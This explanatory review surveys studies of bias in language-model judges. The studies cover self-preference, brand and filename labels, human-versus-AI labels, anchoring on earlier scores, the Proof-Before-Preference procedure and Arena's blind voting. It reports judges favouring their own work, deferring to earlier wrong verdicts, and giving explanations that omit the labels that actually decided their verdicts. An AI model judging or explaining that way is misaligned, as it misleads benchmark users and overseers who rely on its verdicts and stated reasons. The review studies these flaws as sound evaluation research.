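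The table shows how often each judge chose its own posts:

| Judge | No name | True name | Labelled "Gemini" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60% | 18.5% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50% | 44.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% |

Saraf and colleagues report that, overall, the "Claude" label raised posts' scores and the "Gemini" label lowered them, with shifts of up to 50 percentage points in votes and up to 12 in quality marks. All three judges, including Gemini, voted less often for posts labeled "Gemini". When Gemini's posts were labeled "Claude" instead, Gemini chose them 51.4% of the time.

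These results fit a brand effect better than self-preference. The paper also says that, with one set of false names, judges favoured work labelled as their own. But in its examples, Gemini favoured its own posts when they were labelled as Claude's, and Claude favoured its own when they were labelled as ChatGPT's.

The votes probably exaggerate the effect. A slight change in a judge's opinion of two close posts can switch its whole vote. Votes lost by "Gemini" also have to go to another name, so some of the gain for "Claude" may come from the penalty for "Gemini". With quality marks, a judge can raise one post's mark without lowering another's. These marks moved in the same directions as the votes, but by much less.

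The study is also small, with only ten titles. If each judge voted once per title, a share of 50% would have a standard error of 16 percentage points, and even the fall from 60% to 18.5% in Claude's votes for its own posts would be only about twice its standard error. Ten votes cannot produce the reported share of 1.34%, so the judges must have voted repeatedly or divided percentages among the posts. The paper does not specify which. Repeated votes would show how consistent a judge was on these ten titles, but not how it would judge others.

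Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests and no control for the order of the posts. If the posts appeared in the order of their labels, a judge that favoured the first position would seem to favour a name.

The study also cannot separate the effect of a model's brand from the effect of how well it writes. Showing names cost Gemini votes, but the other two judges also chose its posts least often without names, only 7–12% of the time. A judge with an accurate idea of how well the three models write would show the same bias as one influenced by their brands.

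### Changing the filename

Sergey Popov of Cardiff University ran a much larger test on current judges. For the first experiment in *Same Text, Different Filename*, he used four texts of his own that had never been online: an article about junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer and an extract from an unfinished book. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon marked each text from 0 to 10 for writing quality. Each text had either a neutral filename or one that attributed it to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge marked every combination of text and filename 152 times, which gave 10,944 marks in total.

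In Popov's study, compared with a neutral filename or "Sergey", a language model's name in the filename lowered the marks GPT gave by an average of 0.09 points and Gemini's by 0.20, but raised Claude's by 0.12. The largest shift in quality marks that Saraf and colleagues found was far bigger, equivalent to about 1.2 points on the same scale. Popov used newer judges and showed them one text at a time with a name in the filename, whereas the earlier study labelled competing posts.

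The averages conceal larger shifts in individual texts. Changing the filename moved Claude's average mark for the book extract by as much as 0.85 points, or 44% of the gap between its marks for the best and worst of the four texts. The direction also varied. Compared with a rival's name, its own name changed Claude's marks as follows:

| Text | Effect of "Claude" instead of a rival's name |
|---|---|
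| Assignment | −0.09 |
| Book extract | −0.56 |
| Chess article | −0.49 |
| Exam answer | +0.75 |

The average is about −0.10, which looks like a slight bias by Claude against itself. The paper reports a standard error of 0.02, but that applies only to these four texts. If the four are treated as a sample of the texts Claude might judge, the standard error is about 0.30, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether Claude generally favours or penalises its own name.

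The effect of Claude's name also depended on how the judge received the text. The service Popov used removed the names of uploaded files, so he put the filename in the prompt, and Claude's name raised the exam answer's mark from 3.56 to 4.25. In a similar test through Anthropic's own software, the mark was 5.57 without a name and 5.58 with one. When he uploaded the file there, Claude's name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory test on one text, but an effect that disappears or reverses with the delivery method is hard to correct with a fixed adjustment to the mark.

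In the second experiment, the three companies' models each wrote a text for each of 30 briefs. The same judges each marked every text 12 times under each of eight filenames, for 25,920 marks in total. Popov used these marks to measure two forms of self-preference. The first column shows how much higher a judge marked its own company's texts under a neutral filename than the judge's general severity and the writer's general quality would predict. The second shows how much the marks for those texts changed when the filename named the company's own model instead of a rival's.

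| Judge | Own texts, neutral filename | Own name on own texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

The text itself affected GPT's and Gemini's judgments much more than the name did, so removing the names would leave most of these judges' self-preference in place.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

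When Claude favours the label "Claude", it is unclear whether the model is favouring itself or a respected brand. Chae and colleagues instead used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model", which have no brand reputation, and changing the label still moved scores on the seven-point scale.

The judge could still have scored sets labelled "your own" higher because the label implied that a strong model had made them. The individual results make that explanation less likely. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, scored sets labelled as its own 0.65 points above those labelled as another model's, compared with gaps of 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.32 for GPT-5.5. In the blind test, Qwen had scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than other models' selections, so the label apparently raised its scores even though it had no general preference for its own work.

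The phrases also differ in that only one mentions a language model. Popov found that judges marked texts lower under a model's name than under a person's, so some of the penalty for "another language model" could be a penalty for machine authorship. Such a penalty can't explain why eight of the ten judges scored sets labelled "your own" higher than they had scored them blind. A third label, such as "another judge's selection", would help separate the two effects.

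Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals that another model had all rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of ten and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The label seems to have changed both the kind and the quality of proposal the judge expected. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) also found slightly higher reliability ratings when the prompt attributed an answer to the judge. It separately measured willingness to correct a wrong answer, since a model can rate an answer more highly and still correct it.

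Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, separated a model's preference for itself from its preference for a brand by changing what it was told about its identity. Without being told who it was, GPT-4o paired the names of GPT and its rivals with positive and negative words about evenly. It favoured GPT more than 90% of the time when told it was ChatGPT, and less than 1% of the time when told it was Gemini or Claude. Models also favoured the invented name "Kingo" when told it was theirs.

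Pairing words is a long way from judging work, but Lehr and colleagues also asked models to rate the safety of medical chatbots built on different language models. Their figures allow a rough comparison of self and brand. Let d₁ be the rating of the first product minus that of the second when the judge has the first model's identity, and let d₂ be the same difference when it has the second's. If self-preference adds s to the judge's assigned brand and the first brand has an advantage b whatever the judge's identity, then

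s = (d₁ − d₂)/2 and b = (d₁ + d₂)/2

The results on a seven-point scale are:

| Judge | Products compared | d₁ | d₂ | Self, s | Brand, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT and Gemini | +0.15 | −0.55 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT and Claude | +0.25 | −0.16 | 0.21 | +0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and ChatGPT | −0.06 | −0.33 | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini and Claude | −0.14 | −0.38 | 0.12 | −0.26 |

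Self-preference appears in every row, but brand also affects the ratings, and for Gemini it has a larger effect than self-preference. GPT-4o rated the Gemini product above the ChatGPT one when ratings were averaged over the assigned identities, and Gemini did the reverse. These brand effects are not necessarily errors, because a brand's record is relevant to the safety of a medical product, but they would be errors in a judge grading a finished text.

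Models can favour a group with no track record just because they are told they belong to it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions along with the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label. When the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue", it adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time if the peers were also blue and 4.2% of the time if they were green. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of this effect. The experiment tested whether models adopt a peer's answer, which is different from scoring it.

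### When a judge's own work really is better

A judge may often prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes this legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference, where the judge prefers its own answer even though it isn't better. The distinction also matters in blind tests, even though no label can influence the judge.

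Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how badly a simple measure can fail. Judges from four families of open models compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, without ever judging answers they had written themselves. The support that judge family j gives to candidate family c is the share of comparisons it awards to c, counting ties as half. It can be written as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

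where b_c is how good the candidate family is in general and γ_jc is the extra support it gets from this particular judge. The obvious measure compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. But the result is (4/3)(b + γ), so a family of strong writers looks biased even if its judge is fair. Comparing the judge's support for its own family with the other judges' support for that same family removes b and leaves (4/3)γ.

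| Family | Support from own judge | Support from other judges | Simple measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

The simple measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair. The corrected measure gives them the same bias, because Qwen had looked more biased only by writing the best answers. On average, a model family gained 6.7 percentage points when the judge came from the same family.

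Familiar phrasing may explain much of this gain. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to the wording of each answer. The typical word or word fragment was about twice as probable in answers from the judge's own family, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family preference by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity caused the preference, since judges may also share their family's standards for a good answer. The judges were also poor by current standards, giving inconsistent verdicts in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

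If self-preference depends partly on phrasing, that would help explain why Chae and colleagues found no clear self-preference in their blind test, where every model chose from the same ready-made sentences. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the others, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers controlled for the selections' quality and the judges' severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks.

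### Eight models answering doctors' questions

Hiding the names will not solve the problem if judges favour their own writing even without them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured how much hiding names helps. Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that American physicians had asked in practice. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without being shown which model had written which.

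The main measure of self-preference again holds the answer fixed. For each answer, it is

D = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, D is 3. D averaged 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest D, at 2.94. Its win rate against individual competitors implies that it ranked its own answers between first and second on average, while the other judges ranked them between fourth and fifth.

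The researchers then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with every author's name visible. Self-preference fell from 1.24 places with names hidden to 1.15 with names shown, a drop of 0.09 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15), or about 8% of the original effect. If names caused the bias, one would expect showing them to increase it.

An older test gave a different result. *Question Answering on Patient Medical Records with Private Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o showed little preference for its own responses when it wasn't told which they were, but telling it raised their win rate by 13 percentage points. That test covered one judge and far fewer models, so the newer result is a better guide to current judges.

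D has a ceiling, which may make the best writer look fairer than it is. The other judges already placed Claude Opus 5's answers about second on average, so its D could not have been much more than 1. Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competitors, and its D of 0.97 was close to the maximum, though only a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

More importantly, D can't detect a reputation effect that the judges share. Suppose all eight judges rank an answer one place higher when they see the name "Claude Opus 5" on it. Both terms in the formula fall by one, so D stays the same. Comparing gymnastics judges with their panel's median has the same problem. The medical study shows that names barely changed self-preference, but it doesn't show that they had no effect on the rankings. To find out, Ansari and colleagues could use the rankings they already have to compare each model's average rank with and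 without names.

Blind self-preference also isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that considers one treatment best will recommend it in its own answer and rank other answers higher if they agree. The model may be right, and the study has no completed physician review to show whether it is. But even if judges are only applying their own medical opinions, a benchmark with a single judge will favor models that share that judge's opinions. Ansari and colleagues note that OpenAI's models, which had the two largest effects in the study, are also the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks.

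### Names on submitted code

Coding models increasingly work together, so one may have to decide whether to trust another's code. A small experiment tested whether the name of the coding agent changed that decision. Three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each reviewed correct and faulty versions of 63 Python programs, with a line naming the model that had supposedly submitted the code. The reviewer could accept the code or send it for testing. Testing took three minutes and accepting faulty code lost two hours, so accepting saved time on average only if the chance of a fault was below 3/120, or 2.5%.

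Names changed the decisions, but the effects and the ranking of the names differed between reviewers. With English instructions, the name Claude Opus 4.6 raised Qwen's probability of accepting code by 19 percentage points compared with no name. Qwen treated names from its own family less favourably than other models' names. gpt-oss became more cautious whenever the prompt named an author. OpenAI names had the smallest effect on it, while Google's Gemma names changed 34 of its 126 decisions from acceptance to testing.

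A reviewer who can't tell whether code is faulty has good reason to consider the author's record, but that can't justify the whole effect, because invented model names, which have no record, raised Qwen's probability of accepting code by 8 points. Opus 4.6 was released after Qwen's knowledge cutoff, so Qwen was probably responding to the brand or the high version number.

These effects may not apply to coding agents in ordinary use. The reviewers had to decide without reasoning first, and the effects depended on the language of the instructions. With Polish instructions, the gain for Opus 4.6 shrank to 3 points and invented names slightly lowered acceptance. The reported effects are also averages over correct and faulty code, so they don't show how many extra faults reviewers would let through because of a trusted name.

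### Do judges favour the stronger model?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a model's perceived strength. Names such as Claude and Gemini convey both a brand and an impression of its models' capability, while the labels "your own" and "another language model" don't rank the author. Apparently nobody has yet tested judges by giving them identical work and describing only its author's capability, such as "the highest-ranked of eight models", without naming a model or a type of system.

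The closest test comes from Xu and colleagues. Their small judge model gave answers lower scores when they were labeled as GPT-2's, but hardly changed its scores when they were labeled as GPT-4's. OpenAI made both models, so the names differ in the strength they imply but not in brand. This suggests that the judge penalizes a model known to be weak but doesn't reward one known to be strong. However, the two names also differ in age and fame.

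The label effect in *Faithful or Fabricated?* also has more than one possible explanation. Judges may have expected a language model to write better summaries than an older machine-learning method. But because the labels identify a kind of system, judges may instead have favoured language models as their own kind.

Experiments on deference between models offer only indirect evidence. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), two equally capable models deferred to each other unequally when one was described as having higher status. When the researchers gave the higher status to the weaker of two models, the effect disappeared, and each deferred to the other about 75% of the time. A false claim of status may therefore have little influence on a model that can see the other's work. Soffer and colleagues' results also count against simple deference to strong brands. The open models they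 tested followed a wrong majority labelled "GPT" only 6.9% of the time, about half as often as an unlabelled one. But they followed the meaningless green group even less, so the GPT name may have had some influence.

Judges that aren't shown a model's name can also seem to favour stronger models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B was good at rejecting wrong answers from weak models but accepted too many from strong ones. The paper attributes this to the stronger models being more similar to the judge. Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Neither explanation involves reputation, since nobody told the judge which model was strong.

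A direct test would attach three kinds of label to the same texts: a capability rank without a name, the name of a stronger or weaker model from the same company, and a statement of whether the judge wrote the text. Each judge would see each combination of labels in a separate conversation. If judges gave higher scores to texts with a high rank even when those texts were also labeled as another model's work, the stated strength would affect scores independently of self-preference.

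The number of texts would matter more than the number of repetitions. In Popov's first experiment, the effect of Claude's own name had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across texts. If the effect of a capability label varied as much, the researchers would need about 70 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.2 points, however many times each judge marked them.

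## Labels such as expert, human, new and improved

A prompt can influence a judge without naming a model, for example by describing an answer as written by an expert, preferred by most people, or revised. These labels are often informative, because experts usually know more than amateurs and revision usually improves an answer.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested several such labels with a framework called CALM. Six language-model judges compared pairs of answers, then compared them again after a small change. In one test, the prompt claimed that a large majority, such as 90% of people, preferred one answer. Claude 3.5 changed 39% of its verdicts, and GPT-4o, the least affected judge, changed 21%. Each changed fewer than 9% when it repeated the comparison with nothing altered. The size of the claimed majority made little difference.

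In another test, Ye and colleagues added an invented citation to one of the answers. ChatGPT changed 34% of its verdicts, but GPT-4-Turbo changed 15%, barely more than the 14% it changed when simply asked to judge again. Invented books and quotations had more effect than web addresses. They counted changes in either direction, so their figures don't show how many verdicts moved towards the answer with the citation.

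Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured the direction too. Six judges, all now more than a year old, chose between two answers to a factual question from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", or between two short pieces of creative writing. A sentence about each author or text followed the pair, and the researchers then swapped the two sentences. They used 100 pairs of each kind. The table shows how many percentage points the swap moved choices between pieces of creative writing towards the first label in each heading:

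| Judge | "Human" over "language model" | "2025" over "1950" | "Educated" over "uneducated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

The judges also tended to favour work attributed to older authors, but labels for gender and ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects. On factual questions, GPT-4o preferred a "human expert" to an "unknown source" by 18 points, and an ordinary human to an unknown source by 7. Marioriyad and colleagues give no results for unlabelled pairs, so we can't tell whether the label "educated" helped a text or "uneducated" harmed it.

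They report an average shift of 18% for factual answers and 23% for creative writing, and conclude that judges rely on labels more when quality is subjective. Their results for date labels don't fit this conclusion. The "2025" label shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 points on factual questions, almost twice as much as on creative writing, and at least four of the other five judges also shifted more on factual questions. The larger shift on factual questions may be partly reasonable, because a 1950 explanation of a scientific fact may well be out of date, while age doesn't make a story worse.

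### Labels missing from the explanations

Marioriyad and colleagues also had the judges explain each verdict briefly. On average, the explanations mentioned the label 10% of the time for factual answers and 2% for creative writing.

An honest explanation needs to mention a label only if the label affected the verdict. If swapping the labels reverses a verdict, the labels decided it both times, so both explanations should mention them. Qwen's 74-point shift means that education labels decided its verdict on at least 74% of the creative pairs, yet only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. Date labels decided at least 16% of GPT-4o's verdicts on creative writing, and none of its explanations mentioned them.

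A mention of a label in an explanation is also weak evidence that the label affected the verdict. Qwen referred to ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, although swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Someone who checked Qwen by reading its explanations would suspect an ethnic bias that was small or absent, and would miss most of its bias towards educated writers of fiction.

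The prompt may have made these omissions more likely. Judges were instructed to consider correctness and clarity, so they had reason to explain their choices in those terms. They also had to choose before explaining, so the written explanation couldn't have guided the choice.

Ye and colleagues found that judges' explanations sometimes gave citations, including fake ones, as a reason for favouring an answer. When the researchers asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to look for possible causes of bias in a judging prompt, both identified the fake citations 84% of the time. They identified claims about majority opinion 100% and 92% of the time, respectively. Checking the prompt separately therefore seems more promising than reading the judge's explanations, provided the checker doesn't also flag many harmless prompts.

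### People and models on the same material

*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models judge answers to health questions. Health professionals had written some of the answers and GPT-4o the others, and the researchers labelled each as written by a human or an AI, sometimes falsely. Forty people each rated 12 answers on a five-point trust scale. Answers labelled as human averaged 3.80, and those labelled as AI averaged 3.67. The true source had a larger effect in the opposite direction, as GPT-4o's answers averaged 3.85 and the professionals' 3.62.

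Eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the label more often when it credited a human, and at the answer more often when it credited an AI. They may have checked an answer less carefully when they thought a person had written it.

All eight models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, also trusted answers more with the human label than with the AI label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. Sun and colleagues then put a meaningless label, "[TAG]", on the answers. The models trusted these answers at a level closer to that for the human label than for the AI label, so the AI label probably lowered trust more than the human label raised it.

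Sun and colleagues also examined attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each part of a text contributes to a model's next step. Six open models gave more weight per word fragment to the label than to the answer, and more to a human label than to an AI label. The researchers compare this pattern with the eye movements, but the meaningless label often received the most weight without being the most trusted, so high attention is poor evidence that a model relied on what a label meant.

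Another experiment found a much larger effect on people and almost none on models. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, had 505 Americans rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Each participant saw the same description of authorship throughout, or none. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments received these average ratings for logic:

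| Stated author | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The descriptions made little difference to ratings of sound comments, which averaged 3.84. People in the two groups with mainly human authors finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the idea that they read less critically. When GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, their ratings of the comments' logic did not differ significantly between any two descriptions.

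Both studies included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. The difference in questions probably matters more. A reader who can't check a health answer has some reason to base trust on who wrote it, but whether an argument is logical depends only on the argument.

The findings on models may also be closer than they look. In Nahar and colleagues' analysis, the description of the author had a very small but statistically significant overall effect on the models' ratings. With 150 questions, Sun and colleagues could also have detected small differences. Both teams may have found that labels slightly influenced models, which one team called a bias and the other called stability.

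The human label raised people's ratings by 0.13 points in one study and almost a full point in the other. The quality of the texts could explain much of this difference. The health answers came from professionals or GPT-4o, so they were probably sound, and Nahar and colleagues also found little effect on sound comments. Labels may sway people mainly when a text has faults they could overlook. Another possible explanation is that Sun and colleagues' participants saw both labels, so they could try to treat them equally. Repeating the health experiment with some deliberately faulty answers would show which explanation is better.

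The ratings don't support the idea that models resist labels because they are better at spotting fallacies. People who saw no label rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, a larger gap than for any of the models (1.2 points for Gemini and 0.7 for each of the other two). Among people who believed from the label that a human had written the comments, the gap fell to 0.5, smaller than for any of the models.

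A larger study of models supports the view that human and AI labels usually have similar effects. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social and political topics, each presented under ten source conditions, one of which named no source. Compared with no attribution, attributing a statement to "an LLM" lowered average agreement by 0.85 percentage points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34 for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. Attributing it to "a person" also changed agreement by less than a percentage point. With 192,000 ratings, even differences this small were statistically significant.

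Nationality had a much larger effect. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when it was attributed to "a person" to 0% when it was attributed to a Chinese person. The model's reasoning was that a Chinese author would be expected to support Beijing's position. Similarly, Grok's agreement with a call for universal healthcare fell from 95% when it was attributed to "a person" to 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA".

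In these examples, the models seem to have judged whether the opinion suited its supposed author rather than whether it was right. This error differs from trusting some authors more than others, and averaging over many topics can hide it. DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements about the war in Gaza when the supposed author was Chinese.

In scholarly review, an author's name can combine several of these labels, because it can reveal expertise, seniority and nationality. Huber and colleagues' experiment with a Nobel laureate's name shows how much a name can influence human reviewers. Language-model reviewers may have a similar bias, since some of Marioriyad and colleagues' judges strongly favoured "educated" authors. But those judges compared short texts, and a manuscript gives a reviewer much more evidence besides the author's name. Journals can remove the names before sending manuscripts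 to either kind of reviewer.

### Revised answers and earlier scores

A judge who learns that an answer has been revised might expect an improvement, or might suspect that the first version was bad. Ye and colleagues had six judges score revised answers with and without their revision history. When they saw the history, four judges raised their average scores by 0.09 to 0.17 points, while GPT-4o lowered its average by 0.24 and ChatGPT by 0.29. The average change was almost zero. Ye and colleagues report the size of each change without its direction, which makes a mixed result look like a general bias. The history also included the original answer, so judges may have been comparing the two versions.

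An earlier score has a clearer effect. People's numerical estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. To find out whether language-model judges behave similarly, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, where a text needed at least 4 to be accepted. The judges saw each text alone, with a note calling it a revision, or with a note that also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier scores were random numbers below 4, but the judges didn't know this. Each judge scored each text hundreds of times. Compared with scoring the text alone, the full note had these effects:

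| Judge | Change in score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

All the score changes except the last were statistically significant, although the two before it were only narrowly so. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for summaries, creative writing and factual answers.

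Anchoring should pull a score further down when the earlier score is lower. GPT-4.1 showed this pattern on one summary, where each additional point in the earlier score raised the new score by about 0.27. But on a piece of creative writing, its average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made little difference. GPT-4.1 seems to have treated any failing score there as a sign that the text had been rejected before. Calling the text a revision, without giving an earlier score, lowered the average to 4.80 by itself. The experiment included no passing earlier scores, so it can't show whether a good one would raise the new score.

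Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested whether seeing an earlier verdict stops a judge from correcting mistakes. They used 441 real, human-labeled cases from a system that checks marketing messages for prohibited content. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these errors when it didn't see the older model's verdict, but only 25 when it did. For the other 219 cases, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a deliberately wrong verdict, and its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%.

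Hiding earlier verdicts might not have made the system more accurate overall. Every verdict GPT-4.1 was shown in these tests was wrong, so relying on them could only do harm. In the real system, about half were right, and GPT-4.1 working alone was also right only about half the time, on 215 of the 441 cases. It made 23 fewer corrections when it was shown the wrong verdicts. On the cases where the earlier verdict was right, it made 52 mistakes working alone. If seeing the right verdicts had led it to avoid 23 of those mistakes, the gains would have equalled the losses. But the judge would still be a poor independent check, because it would tend to repeat the older model's errors.

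The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier verdicts removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages that the older model had classified correctly. A similar warning did not help on a summary, where an earlier score lowered the new score by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking GPT-4.1 to assess each criterion step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. That comparison used only one text, but a much larger experiment found a similar problem with assessing criteria separately.

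### Locking the evidence before the verdict

*Faithful or Fabricated?* proposes a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference to stop judges from choosing first and finding reasons afterwards. When comparing two summaries of a document, the judge works in this order:

1. It writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It may not give a verdict yet.
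2. The notes are now locked. Using nothing else, the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
3. It combines the scores with equal weights and picks the summary with the higher total, or declares a tie. A one-sentence justification must refer to the locked notes.

The experiment compared this procedure with an ordinary prompt and with a prompt that listed the same four criteria but didn't require the judge to lock any evidence. Five small open models judged 1,000 pairs of summaries by the same language model, with one in each pair falsely labelled as the work of an older method. The table shows how often judges chose the summary labelled as a language model's, first without labels and then with them:

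| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Criteria without locking | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% → 100% | 10% → 68% | 3% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% → 86% | 11% → 66% | 4% → 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% → 100% | 21% → 92% | 9% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% → 75% | 17% → 87% | 6% → 7% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% → 100% | 14% → 81% | 5% → 5% |

The labels had a larger effect when judges used criteria without locking than when they used the ordinary prompt. The paper attributes this to criteria giving a judge more ways to justify a preference the label has already suggested. Two paraphrases always differ a little, so a judge who expects one to be better can call it more fluent or more complete.

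Criteria also produced a larger shift because judges who used them declared more ties before the labels were added. With the ordinary prompt, judges never declared a tie, so they already chose the favoured summary about half the time by chance, and the labels could raise that by only about 50 percentage points. Three judges reached that maximum. With criteria, judges declared ties in 71–84% of unlabelled pairs, which left far more verdicts for the labels to change. Despite the larger shift, once the labels appeared, four of the five judges chose the favoured summary less often with criteria than with the ordinary prompt.

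Proof-Before-Preference also produced ties in 82–94% of pairs without labels. This was usually the right verdict, since two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But a judge that called every pair a tie would look perfectly unbiased in this test, so the results don't show how well the procedure recognises a summary that really is better.

However, the frequent ties can't fully explain why the labels had less influence under the stricter procedure. Judges who used criteria without locking also declared most pairs ties at first, then abandoned most of those ties when they saw the labels. Something in the stricter procedure prevented this, possibly the locked notes, the required quotations or the numerical scores, but the experiment didn't test these separately.

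In a further test, judges saw misleading labels, gave a verdict, and then saw the correct labels. They changed 76–85% of their verdicts with the ordinary prompt, 76–82% with criteria alone and 5–22% with Proof-Before-Preference.

The results for reversed labels leave some doubt about what the judges were responding to. With the ordinary prompt, most judges chose the same summary as before. One passage of the paper implies that the displayed labels had switched places, in which case the judges can't have been following what the labels meant. According to another, the labels stayed where they were, which would make the result unsurprising.

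If the procedure works as intended, it mainly protects the step in which a judge turns observations into a score, which is where Findlay found the effect of reputation in skating. A judge that sees the label while writing its notes could still overlook a favoured author's mistakes, and locking the notes would then preserve the omission. An evaluator could prevent this by hiding the label until the notes are complete. If the label should not affect the score, the evaluator can leave it out.

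## Blind voting on the Arena leaderboard

Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, hides the models' names until the user has voted. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena before taking its current name. It also sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. In 2026 Arena counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

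Visitors still choose between answers from two unnamed models, or declare a tie, and see the names only after voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't count.

Under Arena's rules of 30 April 2026, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard. Only publicly available models can be listed, though developers may test unreleased models under codenames. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted some votes from ordinary chats. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site turns a tenth of single-model conversations into contests between two randomly chosen models.

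### What hidden names leave in place

Arena hides the models' names until after each vote, so voters can't use them to favour a famous company or a higher version number. Some voters may still recognise a model's style, which seeing the names afterwards helps them learn. Even a small share of such voters could affect a model's score. If one voter in ten recognises a model and votes for it 70% of the time when it deserves 50%, its overall share rises to 52%, a gain of 14 Elo points.

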